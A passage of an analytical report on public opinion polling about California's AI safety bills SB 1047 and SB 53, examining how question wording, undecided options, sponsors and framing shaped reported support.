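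The poll also tested Ball's main concern more directly. Asked which worried them more, 54 percent chose the risk of bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 percent chose the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed-source models. Ball's argument therefore had a sizeable audience, but more people were worried about misuse. (A separate question asked whether California should act before Congress.)

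### How each side used the joint poll

AIPI's headline was that 2.5 times as many voters supported SB 1047 as opposed it, which was accurate for the first question. For the question that named supporters and critics, the ratio was about 1.5. AIPI published the smaller leads in the same release, but described support as "strong across party lines" even where only 45 to 50 percent of each group sided with the bill's supporters. Ball had helped draft the questions, but AIPI still chose its most favorable result for the headline.

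Supporters repeated that number after the veto. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based largely on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, presented the poll as a fair answer to the Chamber's "biased" one. The post reported the result as 62 to 25 and left out the two narrower leads.

AIPI's release doesn't quote Ball on the findings, and Ball didn't bring them up when Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed the politics of the bill at length. The nearest thing to a response is a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes from an essay Ball wrote after the veto. Ball warned AI safety campaigners against joining a broader movement hostile to AI, but conceded that "given public sentiment about AI" this might be the easiest route for them. Ball evidently thought the public was wary of AI, but the passage doesn't show that Ball accepted that voters wanted this bill.

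### What joint drafting can't fix

Even a fairly worded question can give misleading results if the sample doesn't represent voters. AIPI used opt-in web panels, as in its earlier polls, and surveyed only in English, so it missed voters who needed another language. It weighted the answers by education, gender, race, past vote and "survey engagement", but weighting can't remove every difference between panel members and other voters.

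Ball's involvement also could not make respondents familiar with the bill. Many were probably forming an opinion as they read, based on a paragraph written by two people who had spent months thinking about AI policy. The size of the drop between the first question and the one with names suggests that some of those opinions were easy to change.

### The university poll

The California Elections and Policy Poll is a recurring academic survey. The September 2024 poll was mostly about the coming elections, but it also asked several policy questions, including one on SB 1047. A research centre at California State University, Long Beach, sponsored the poll, and Christian Grose of the University of Southern California (USC) conducted it with colleagues from USC, Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona. None of the three universities took part in the fight over the bill.

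USC's *State poll* (2024) surveyed 1,685 likely voters between 12 and 25 September and found that 56.9 percent supported SB 1047 and 14.7 percent opposed it. Grose called the bill "quite popular" with voters, and said it had divided Democratic politicians because some feared it would drive away innovation and jobs.

USC published these results on 30 September, the day after the veto, so campaigners couldn't cite the most independent poll on the bill while Newsom was deciding. The joint poll was available earlier, since AIPI's release describes the bill as still under consideration.

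#### Who was in the sample

The university team usually draws its samples at random from the voter file. Grose, Mendez Garcia and colleagues (2024), *California Elections and Policy Poll (CEPP)*, did this for a statewide poll in January, and USC's *California House poll* (2024) did it for congressional districts during the same weeks as the September survey. Both included only people who said they were extremely or somewhat likely to vote. The district polls were available in five languages. If the September survey used the same approach, its results generalise to the electorate better than those from AIPI's web panels.

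The reported margin of error of 2.4 points does not account for weighting, but support would be above 50 percent even if the margin were twice as large.

#### What the question may have said

USC's announcement describes SB 1047 as requiring developers of advanced AI models "to adopt safety measures" but doesn't reproduce the survey question. If the question described the bill similarly, respondents learned less about it than those in the joint poll did, and may have heard no argument against it.

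Pollsters with no stake in a bill have less reason to slant a question, but the January questionnaire shows that academics can do it too. Grose and colleagues asked whether voters supported a legal argument that would make it easier to "clean and remove" homeless encampments, and their description included no argument from the other side. Seventy-four percent said they supported it. The researchers noted, about a measure on oil wells, that the wording on the ballot would matter for the final vote.

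### How many people took neither side

The table shows the university result and the three results from the joint poll. The "neither" column is 100 minus the two sides' percentages, except in the third row, where it is the share AIPI reported as unsure.

| Question | For the bill or its supporters | Against | Neither | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint poll: one argument per side | 62% | 25% | 13% | 37 |
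| Joint poll: fuller arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | 26 |
| Joint poll: named supporters and critics | 48% | 33% | 19% | 15 |
| University poll | 56.9% | 14.7% | 28.4% | 42 |

The two polls differ less on the lead than on the number of opponents. The group on neither side was almost twice as large as the opposition in the university poll, but only half as large as the opposition in the joint poll's first question. Hearing an argument against the bill may have turned some undecided people into opponents, although the different samples and answer options could also have contributed.

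In the university survey, 28 percent took neither side on SB 1047, compared with about 23 percent on Proposition 36, a ballot measure on theft and drug crimes. Among Los Angeles County respondents, 47 percent took neither side on a plan to reorganise the county's government. In January only 8 percent had said they didn't know whether they wanted a higher minimum wage. Voters may still have known much less about SB 1047 than about Proposition 36, because it is easy to approve of "safety measures" without having heard of the bill.

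If every undecided respondent in the university poll had opposed SB 1047, the bill would still have led by 57 to 43. Under the same assumption, it would have trailed by 48 to 52 on the joint poll's question that named supporters and critics.

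## Why the numbers differ: question wording, missing options and sponsors

Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 80 percent in the published polls. The table lists the polls by date and shows which side's arguments respondents heard. "Probably" means that the pollster's announcement doesn't list the answer options, but the percentages leave room for undecided respondents.

| Date (2024) | Sponsor | Arguments given | "Not sure" offered | Support | Oppose | Net support |
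|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with David Binder Research | For | Not published | 77% | Not published | – |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | Both | Yes | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| 4–5 August | AI Policy Institute | Probably both | Probably | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce, survey by Rosenblatt | Against | No, only "neutral" | 28% | 46% | −18 |
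| Late August | AI Policy Institute, reported by The American Prospect | Both | Not reported | 70% | Not reported | – |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action, national sample | For | Yes | 78% | 12% | +66 |
| Same poll, "sign it" or "reject it" | As above | As above | No | 80% | 20% | +60 |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | Both | Probably | 62% | 25% | +37 |
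| 12–25 September | Three universities, announced by USC | Not published | Probably | 56.9% | 14.7% | +42 |
| September | Latino Community Foundation, Latino voters only | Not reported | Not reported | 75% | Not reported | – |

Support varied with the arguments respondents heard. It was 77 or 78 percent among those who heard only about the dangers the bill addressed, between 59 and 70 percent among those who heard both sides, and 28 percent among those who heard only the case against. But these were different people questioned at different times, so chance and differences between the samples have to be ruled out before the gaps can be attributed to the arguments.

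### Chance and skewed samples

Compare the two polls from early August. The AI Policy Institute found 65 percent support, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Less than a week later Rosenblatt found 28 percent, with a margin of 3.1 points. Chance errors in two separate samples are independent and sometimes cancel out, so the margin on the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. It is the square root of the sum of their squares:

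√(4.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 5.8 points

The gap was 37 points, more than six times the combined margin of error. Even doubling the Chamber's margin to allow for weighting would raise the combined margin to only about 8 points.

Wording is a much better explanation for most of the gap than a skewed sample, though skew is a more serious possibility than random sampling error because the margin of error doesn't cover it. In AIPI's early August poll, 57 percent of Republicans supported the bill, so even if Bold Decision, the Chamber's pollster, had questioned only Republicans, it would have been expected to find about twice the support it did. The Chamber's respondents weren't unusually keen on AI either. Rosenblatt found that before they read anything about jobs or SB 1047, 33 percent had a positive view of AI, 26 percent had a negative one, and most of the rest were neutral. The samples may still have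 differed in other ways.

### The missing "not sure"

A pollster can also raise measured support by removing the undecided option, even if the bill's description stays the same. In the universities' poll, 56.9 percent supported SB 1047 and 14.7 percent opposed it. Counting only the people who took a side, about 79 percent were in favour and 21 percent against. The same calculation works for a question AIPI asked in July about whether Newsom should sign the bill.

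| Question | As published | Among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| USC: support or oppose SB 1047 | 57–15 | 79–21 |
| AI Policy Institute, July: should Newsom sign it? | 52–14 | 79–21 |
| Economic Security Project Action: should Newsom sign it? | 80–20 | 80–20 |

A campaigner could therefore report either 52 percent or 80 percent for almost the same balance of opinion. The last row comes from a national sample, so the close match is partly luck, but the same arithmetic applies to any population.

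Leaving out undecided people also assumes that they would split like everyone else, but they may not. In Economic Security Project Action's national sample, support rose by 2 points and opposition by 8 when YouGov removed the "not sure" option. If nobody switched sides, four fifths of the undecided chose "reject it".

The AI Policy Institute's July survey shows that people readily give an opinion when they have no easy way to decline. Twenty-two percent of respondents weren't sure whether they supported SB 1047, and 38 percent weren't sure whether their representatives should vote for it. The institute then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure" as an option. Sixty percent called it "just right" and 25 percent wanted it to be tougher. Many of these respondents had just said they didn't know whether they wanted the bill.

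The pattern persists even though AI is now much more prominent. In July 2026 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and 89 percent supported making companies disclose their safety tests. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56 percent chose an option saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation. The questions are different, so the 56 percent can't simply be subtracted from the 89, but many people who back a rule evidently don't feel able to judge a specific dispute about it.

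### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Political scientists call an opinion that someone makes up on the spot a non-attitude. In the best-known demonstration, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Do you believe the polls on nonprofit issues* (2014).

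When people give opinions on issues they know nothing about, the usual explanation is pressure to answer rather than lying. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) gave random groups of respondents different versions of questions on three invented topics. They concluded that much of the tendency to give an opinion came from this pressure, which was created by the phrasing of the question and the way interviewers handled "don't know". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two sociologists who ran many of the classic experiments on survey wording, asked about real but very obscure bills. About a third of people offered a view, and far fewer did so when the interviewer explicitly offered "no opinion" as an option.

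YouGov later repeated the Public Affairs Act question in Britain. Jones reported in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9 percent wanted to repeal the act and 9 percent wanted to keep it.

The people in Cincinnati who gave an opinion also divided about evenly, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*. People who know nothing about a law and learn nothing about it from the question have no reason to lean either way. But in the universities' poll, supporters of SB 1047 outnumbered opponents by almost four to one, so most respondents can't have been answering at random. They were probably applying a general view, such as that companies should test dangerous products, to a bill they had just heard of. Such a preference is real, but it is more about safety testing than about SB 1047.

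Naming a politician in a question gives people another cue for their answer. In 1995 the *Washington Post* told respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal the fictitious act. Brookings reports that 43 percent gave an opinion this time, with Democrats siding with Clinton and Republicans opposing him.

*National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, shows a similar pattern for real AI legislation, a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. After reading that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the main people behind the proposal, 71 percent of Democrats said their party's leaders should oppose it. The two questions also asked different things, so Trump's name may not explain the whole difference.

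### Arguments, agreement and order

Schuman and Presser also tested what happens when a question includes a reason to say no. They asked some respondents whether they favoured or opposed requiring all workers at a unionised company to join the union. They offered others the alternative that each worker should be free to decide. Support for compulsory membership was 32 percent with the first wording and 23 percent with the second. Adding only "or oppose" to a question, without a counterargument, usually made little difference.

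A drop of that size would explain much of the gap between the 77 or 78 percent support in polls that gave only the case for SB 1047 and the 59 to 70 percent in polls that gave both sides. It would not explain the Chamber's 28 percent, but the Chamber's question included a counterargument and differed in other ways too.

Support can stay above the range AIPI found even after people hear counterarguments. Researchers at the University of Maryland brief people on a policy and show them arguments for and against it, which experts on each side have reviewed, before asking for a decision. In their survey, 79 percent still favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions about people to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 percent in 2024. That proposal has little to do with frontier models, but the result suggests that support for testing AI doesn't come only from one-sided questions.

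Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and 60 percent did. They asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame, and 57 percent did. If the groups were alike, at least one person in six would have agreed with both statements.

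None of the main SB 1047 questions used agree-or-disagree statements, but many later questions on AI do. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a national survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, include three such statements. Between 82 and 86 percent of respondents agreed with each, and the most popular was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". In the same survey, 71 percent supported a bill requiring safety tests before release when they also read that it might slow innovation and give the government too much control. The policies differ, but agreement bias and the lack of counterarguments probably both increased agreement with the statements.

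In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller offered a theory that connects these effects. He argued that most people don't have a finished opinion on each issue. They have a store of partly conflicting considerations, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that California needs jobs. A question about biological weapons brings up the first belief, and a question about companies leaving the state brings up the second.

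One of Zaller's examples was a 1948 experiment in which Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send back the news as they saw it. Thirty-seven percent said yes. When the same question, worded identically, followed one about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73 percent said yes, because people now had fairness in mind.

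Bold Decision asked about SB 1047 right after a passage about investment and jobs, so Zaller's theory predicts that many respondents still had the economy in mind. Nobody ran the survey in a different order, so there is no way to tell how much that passage mattered compared with the attack on the bill itself.

A later industry poll suggests how much arguments can move people within one survey. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters whether they preferred a single national policy on AI development or "50 individual states mandating their own", and 71 percent chose the national policy. Morning Consult then presented twelve more items, nearly all about the drawbacks of state laws, and repeated the question. Support for the national policy rose to 75 percent.

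Four points is a small change after twelve items. But respondents had already read about China winning the AI race and the value of a single national standard before they first answered, so their first answer was not a neutral baseline. The wording of the options may also explain much of the result, since "50 individual states" sounds unmanageable even without an argument against it.

### Experiments on AI regulation

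Comparing published polls always leaves some doubt, because the respondents, dates and questions all differ. An experiment avoids this by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same material. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports such an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read about the environmental benefits of AI and others about its environmental costs. Reading about the benefits made people more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for using AI. So the Chamber's approach of praising AI before asking about a law can reduce support for the law even when the praise is unrelated to it.

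*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, measured which features of a regulation people value. In each task, respondents compared two invented proposals that varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The features were combined at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. People tended to prefer safety to innovation and government rules to company rules. Since neither side of a campaign wrote the choices, this is better evidence of a general lean towards regulation than any of the SB 1047 polls, but it doesn't show how people would weigh audits, penalties or a new state board.

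#### AIPI's eight framings

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used its June 2026 survey to test whether support for federal oversight of advanced AI depended on wording. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported support ranging from 59 to 78 percent across eight framings. Five framings asked respondents to choose between two approaches or say they weren't sure, and three asked about a single proposal. The last column of the table shows whether respondents read any reason to prefer the other side.

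| Framing | For oversight | Other side | Reason for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| A bill requiring tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
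| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

Oversight won comfortably on all eight questions, which is evidence that a majority doesn't depend on one favorable wording. But the questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range can't be attributed to wording alone.

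The 78 percent result is the least informative. Respondents could choose between standards to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, and no regulation, with users solely responsible for illegal activity. The AI Policy Institute says its forced choices pair each option with "its strongest objection", but this one contains no objection to the standards.

The alternative offered made an even bigger difference when AIPI asked, in the same survey, about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The two questions worded the ban almost identically, yet support for it was 42 points lower in the second, more than the gap between AIPI's and the Chamber's polls in August 2024.

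People with clear, consistent preferences can produce that result. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation but reject it in favor of standards. A forced choice measures which of two options people prefer, so a headline that reports support for the winning option without naming the other leaves out half of the finding.

Support for a ban on local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with AI rules.

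It is also unclear whether AIPI gave different versions to different respondents. Its report describes split-sample experiments, which work that way, but its toplines give no group size for these eight questions, although they give one for other questions that only some people answered. If everyone answered all eight, some people may have tried to stay consistent, and the true effect of wording could be larger than 19 points.

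More importantly, AIPI left startups, open-source models, the size of any penalty and the cost of compliance out of all eight questions. It also didn't name prominent supporters and critics, although its joint poll with Dean Ball had done so. AIPI's 59 percent is the lowest figure among the questions it wrote, and a determined opponent could probably write one that scored lower.

### Three ways a sponsor can shape a poll

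#### Writing the question

The universities' poll was the most independent, so it is a rough benchmark for the sponsored ones. It found net support of 42 points. AIPI found 39 and 40 points when it controlled the wording, so its sponsorship doesn't seem to have changed the lead much. Economic Security Project Action found a much larger lead of 66 points, though its sample was national. The Chamber's result differed most, at 60 points below the universities'.

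The yardstick itself may be off, because USC's unpublished question could have favoured the bill.

#### Choosing what to release

Six published polls on SB 1047 each had a single sponsor with a known position on the bill, and all six results favoured the sponsor's side. Slanted wording could explain this, and so could sponsors not publishing unfavourable polls. Outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart because nobody has a list of the polls that campaigns commissioned but didn't publish.

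Selective reporting within a published poll is easier to see. David Binder Research published the rise in support after voters heard more about the bill, but no result for voters who heard the case against it. The Chamber released its results before its question wording. Economic Security Project Action put the 80 percent figure in its headline, although the lead was larger on the question that allowed "not sure".

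TechNet's summary of its poll changed what people had agreed to. In the poll, 68 percent of voters agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. The key findings at the top of the document dropped the word "national" and said these voters thought states "should not set security standards". Many people who think a state shouldn't run national security would be happy for it to set safety rules for companies. TechNet also led with the 75 percent who wanted a national policy after reading its arguments, and gave the figure from before they read them, 71 percent, only in the detailed results.

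#### Letting respondents know who is asking

People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. In 1999 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz asked students to explain a mass murder described in a newspaper report. Students whose questionnaire carried the letterhead of an institute for personality research gave more explanations based on the killer's character, while those who saw that of an institute for social research put more weight on the circumstances.

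This probably mattered less for SB 1047, because none of the published questions named the sponsor. Two comparisons also suggest that who runs a survey makes little difference when the wording is the same. David Binder Research and YouGov got nearly identical results from nearly identical wording. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) paid YouGov to repeat some of AIPI's questions word for word. AIPI says the results "tracked closely", but its 2026 report gives no figures. Respondents could still guess a sponsor's view from a question's tone, and few would have thought the pollster was neutral after reading about "orders from state bureaucrats".

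### Should states or Washington regulate AI?

One of the main arguments over SB 1047 was whether California should act on AI or leave it to the federal government. Each side had polls showing voters agreed with it.

In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked whether California should lead on regulating AI or avoid "harsh regulations" that might push companies out. Respondents preferred leading by 57 percent to 16. A month later Rosenblatt, polling for the Chamber, asked whether policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal or state level, and respondents preferred federal by 51 percent to 25. Both results could be accurate. AIPI didn't offer federal regulation as an option, so someone who wanted it had to choose between California leading, avoiding harsh rules and "not sure". The Chamber's question came immediately after an attack on a state bill.

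In AIPI and Dean Ball's September poll, 47 percent of respondents wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI. The added condition about Congress probably explains much of the difference from the Chamber's result, because a voter can prefer a federal law and still want a state law when there is no federal one, as in 2024.

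The same disagreement returned in November 2025, when Congress was considering blocking state AI laws. TechNet and Demand Progress, which were on opposite sides, polled national samples within days of each other. So did the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes blocking state laws, with YouGov.

| Poll | Choice offered | For state rules | Against state rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
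| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | State level or federal level | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September 2024 | California leads if Congress doesn't act, or federal government only | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | 50 states' own policies, or one national policy | 29% | 71% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | National minimum plus state additions, or one national standard | 53% | 34% | 13% |
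| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Oppose or support blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |

TechNet's poll asked voters to choose between 50 state policies and one national policy, with no option in between. Demand Progress offered a national minimum that states could add to, and more respondents chose it than a single national standard. The Institute for Family Studies asked about Congress putting an AI rule into a military bill, so some of the 57 percent who were opposed may have objected to the use of that bill rather than to the rule itself.

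TechNet's survey included one real experiment on question wording. About half the sample read a statement that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and the others read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". In TechNet's results, 64 percent agreed with the first version and 60 percent with the second. The difference is just within sampling error, so there is no sign that mentioning California made voters more opposed to state control of AI.

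Many people apparently want both levels of government involved. Common Sense Media's 2025 *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73 percent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. The Chamber's question didn't include that answer. The industry has a better case on who should take the lead. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 52 percent chose the federal government over the states.

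The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey shows how one set of answers can support either campaign. Half of voters thought states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules without that limit, 16 percent would not let states regulate AI, and 14 percent weren't sure. The institute added the 50 and 20 percent together and reported that 70 percent wanted states to keep some authority. An opponent could just as accurately add the 50 and 16 percent and report that 66 percent either reject state regulation now or would allow it only until Congress acts.

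### When polled support meets a campaign

Ballot measures are a harder test of public support than polls, because voters decide after months of argument. Gun control is the best-known cautionary example. National polls in 2016 routinely found more than 80 percent support for background checks on all gun buyers. That November, Maine and Nevada voted on measures to extend the checks to most private sales. Maine's failed with about 48 percent in favour, and Nevada's passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of more than a million.

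Supporters outspent opponents in both states, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result. By then, voters were judging a particular law rather than a simple idea, opponents had told them how it might affect ordinary gun owners, and the issue had become tied to party loyalty. Many people in Maine and Nevada own guns, so national polls are an imperfect guide to opinion there, but that alone is unlikely to account for a fall of more than 30 points.

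California's 2024 ballot gave less reason to distrust polls. In the same survey that asked about SB 1047, USC and its partners found Proposition 36, the measure on theft and drug crimes, ahead by 57.9 percent to 19.0, close to the result for SB 1047. Proposition 36 passed in November by about 68 to 32. The early majority held, and undecided voters split fairly evenly, with slightly more voting no.

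Proposition 33, the rent control measure on the same ballot, never had majority support. The Berkeley IGS Poll (2024) found 40 percent of likely voters in favour in early August and 37 percent a month before the election. On election day 40 percent voted for it, so nearly all the undecided voters must have voted no or not voted on it.

SB 1047 would have won a referendum by about 70 to 30 if the undecided had split as they did over Proposition 36, but it would have lost badly if its support had fallen as much as support for background checks did. Proposition 36 is the closer match in its starting numbers, but it dealt with crimes that voters had heard about for years. Frontier models were less familiar, so voters would have had to rely more on the campaigns and on politicians they trusted. The joint poll's question that named supporters and critics came closest to simulating a campaign, and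 the bill's lead on that question shrank to 15 points.

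## Polling around SB 53

Neither side appears to have published a poll that named or described SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Searches for the names of the bill and its sponsors found none. Campaigns often poll privately, so both sides may have had unreleased results. Published surveys did cover several of the bill's main ideas, and pollsters later asked whether Congress should override state laws like it.

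SB 53's sponsors relied on endorsements and policy arguments rather than polls. When Senator Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, Encode AI (2025) published endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several technology executives, but no polling. It argued that the bill followed the advice of Newsom's own working group and wrote into law promises that the largest AI companies had already made. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) didn't mention public opinion either. A year earlier, the group's director, Teri Olle, had used the YouGov poll on SB 1047 to argue that "the majority of people still agree" about regulating AI.

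The bill's opponents were also quieter than in 2024. They complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, but mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

### Support for the bill's main ideas

The most detailed evidence comes from *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), which used YouGov to survey 1,601 Californian adults in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The Carnegie Endowment takes no position on legislation, but Carnegie's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped lead the working group whose report shaped SB 53. The results came out on 9 October, ten days after the bill was signed, so neither side could quote them during the campaign.

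Whistleblower protection was the bill's most popular idea. Seventy-nine percent of respondents supported a state policy to protect people at technology companies who speak out when their employers use AI illegally, and 8 percent opposed it. Support was almost equal among Democrats (86 percent) and Republicans (84 percent), but higher among registered voters (83 percent) than among people who weren't registered (60 percent). The policy in the question covers far more people than SB 53, which protects only employees who work on catastrophic risks.

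Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that the government should require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they would prevent harm. This question was the survey's closest match to the core of SB 53, but it describes SB 1047 just as well. Both bills required a safety plan. They differed on whether the state could penalise a company for releasing a dangerous model. The question didn't cover that, so people who preferred the vetoed SB 1047 and people who preferred the signed SB 53 could both have agreed.

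In the same survey, 72 percent agreed that organisations investing in AI should help establish guidelines for its safe use. The two answers fit SB 53 quite well, since companies write their own safety frameworks and the state can penalise those that don't follow them. But Klaus and colleagues didn't ask about that combination, and agreement bias may have raised both figures.

The public computing cluster, CalCompute, polled worst. Forty-five percent wanted the state to create one, even though respondents were told its goal was to make AI "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all". Fifty-six percent of Democrats were in favour, while more Republicans opposed the idea than supported it. CalCompute was in both bills, so it can't explain why only SB 53 became law.

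Fifty-three percent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3 percent strongly disagreed. Sixty percent of Democrats strongly agreed, compared with 46 percent of Republicans. These figures show a general preference for safety, but respondents didn't have to say how much innovation they would give up. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (CISSM, 2025) reports that majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI within the United States after being given arguments on both sides.

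One set of figures in the Carnegie report must be wrong. It reports that 67 percent of all Californians agreed that making AI safe needs a nationwide effort, but that 97 percent of those aged 45 and over and 69 percent of younger people strongly agreed. The two groups can't both be above the overall figure. The mistake doesn't affect the results on whistleblowers or testing, but it is a reason to be careful with the report's breakdowns by age.

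A second survey, from a group with a clearer interest, had similar results. TechEquity campaigns on technology and economic fairness, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed TechEquity's lobbying arm among SB 53's supporters in July. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) draws on a survey of an online panel of 1,400 adults, conducted between 29 April and 8 May, and two later focus groups. Seventy percent said that AI needed strong laws to make it fair and that voluntary rules didn't go far enough.

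That is only indirect support for SB 53, which made voluntary commitments binding, because respondents answered two months before Wiener added the transparency rules to the bill, and the question was about fairness rather than catastrophes. SB 53 also does little about the policies that TechEquity found most popular, which were protecting privacy (81 percent), protecting civil rights (73 percent) and preventing discrimination (73 percent).

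People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were less worried about its risks but more strongly in favour of regulating it. If their self-ratings are reliable, support for regulation doesn't come only from fear of the unfamiliar. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* (2025), the pollster's report on the survey, tells lawmakers that if they regulate AI independently of the industry, public "permission to innovate will follow". A single survey can't show how the public would react to a law that didn't yet exist.

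### Catastrophic risk was a lesser worry

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, but both surveys found that Californians worried more about everyday harms. The table shows the share who expressed concern about each risk. Because the two surveys asked different questions, comparing risks within a column is more reliable than comparing percentages across columns.

| Risk | Carnegie | TechEquity |
|---|---|---|
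| Loss of privacy | 72% | 58% |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 64% | 59% |
| Cybersecurity harms | 61% | – |
| Deepfakes | 58% | 64% |
| Loss of human control of AI | 56% | – |
| Job losses (TechEquity: low-paid jobs) | 49% | 52% |
| AI manipulating financial markets | – | 40% |
| Chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 38% | – |
| AI taking control of nuclear weapons | – | 34% |

The 38 percent for weapons contrasts sharply with the 2024 polls, in which campaigners for SB 1047 relied heavily on the threat of biological weapons. People who react to a question that mentions such weapons may still choose other worries from a long list.

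More than 38 percent of respondents cared about the dangers SB 53 addresses, though. More than half were worried about losing control of AI. Sixty-one percent were worried about cybersecurity, which overlaps with the large cyberattacks that lawmakers had in mind, but many of them were probably thinking of stolen passwords. People can also support precautions against a danger that isn't among their main worries. Klaus and colleagues leave open whether the 38 percent figure reflects considered judgement or less awareness of the danger.

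### Voters and policy professionals

Two surveys by Politico and researchers at UC Berkeley compared ordinary voters with people who follow policy for a living. The second took place while the Assembly was considering SB 53. The researchers questioned 1,445 registered voters between 28 July and 12 August 2025. Over nearly the same period, they also questioned 512 subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive news service that lobbyists, officials and political staff use.

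The professionals wanted more regulation of social media than the voters did. Politico's *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025) reports that 75 percent of professionals and 60 percent of voters supported fact-checking of posts, while 67 and 50 percent, respectively, supported blocking students' access to social media at school. The usual complaint about SB 1047 was the opposite, that politicians were less willing to regulate than the public. But neither question was about AI, and Politico Pro subscribers aren't a representative sample of the people who make decisions in Sacramento.

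The voters' answers on AI were mixed. Seventy-two percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans wanted labels on AI-generated images and deepfakes, a kind of transparency rule very different from SB 53's. A second Politico story, *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), reports that 58 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats trusted American technology companies to make good policy decisions about developing and regulating AI. About as many Republicans (59 percent) trusted the federal government. Neither political party had the trust of more than half of all voters, nor did the state or federal government.

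TechEquity also found that only 35 percent of respondents trusted the state to control AI, and 32 percent trusted the federal government. TechEquity presented this as a nine-point advantage for the state in net trust, which is correct to within rounding but makes a small difference sound larger. Californians may prefer state regulation without having much confidence in the state.

The first Politico and Berkeley survey, in April, compared voters' and professionals' views on AI, but only about jobs. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds*, 50 percent of voters and 58 percent of professionals thought AI was harming traditional jobs. About 25 percent of professionals expected AI to displace workers, compared with 34 percent of voters. Jack Citrin, a Berkeley political scientist who helped direct the survey, suggested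 that the professionals knew more about AI and had safer jobs.

### The Chamber's advertising campaign

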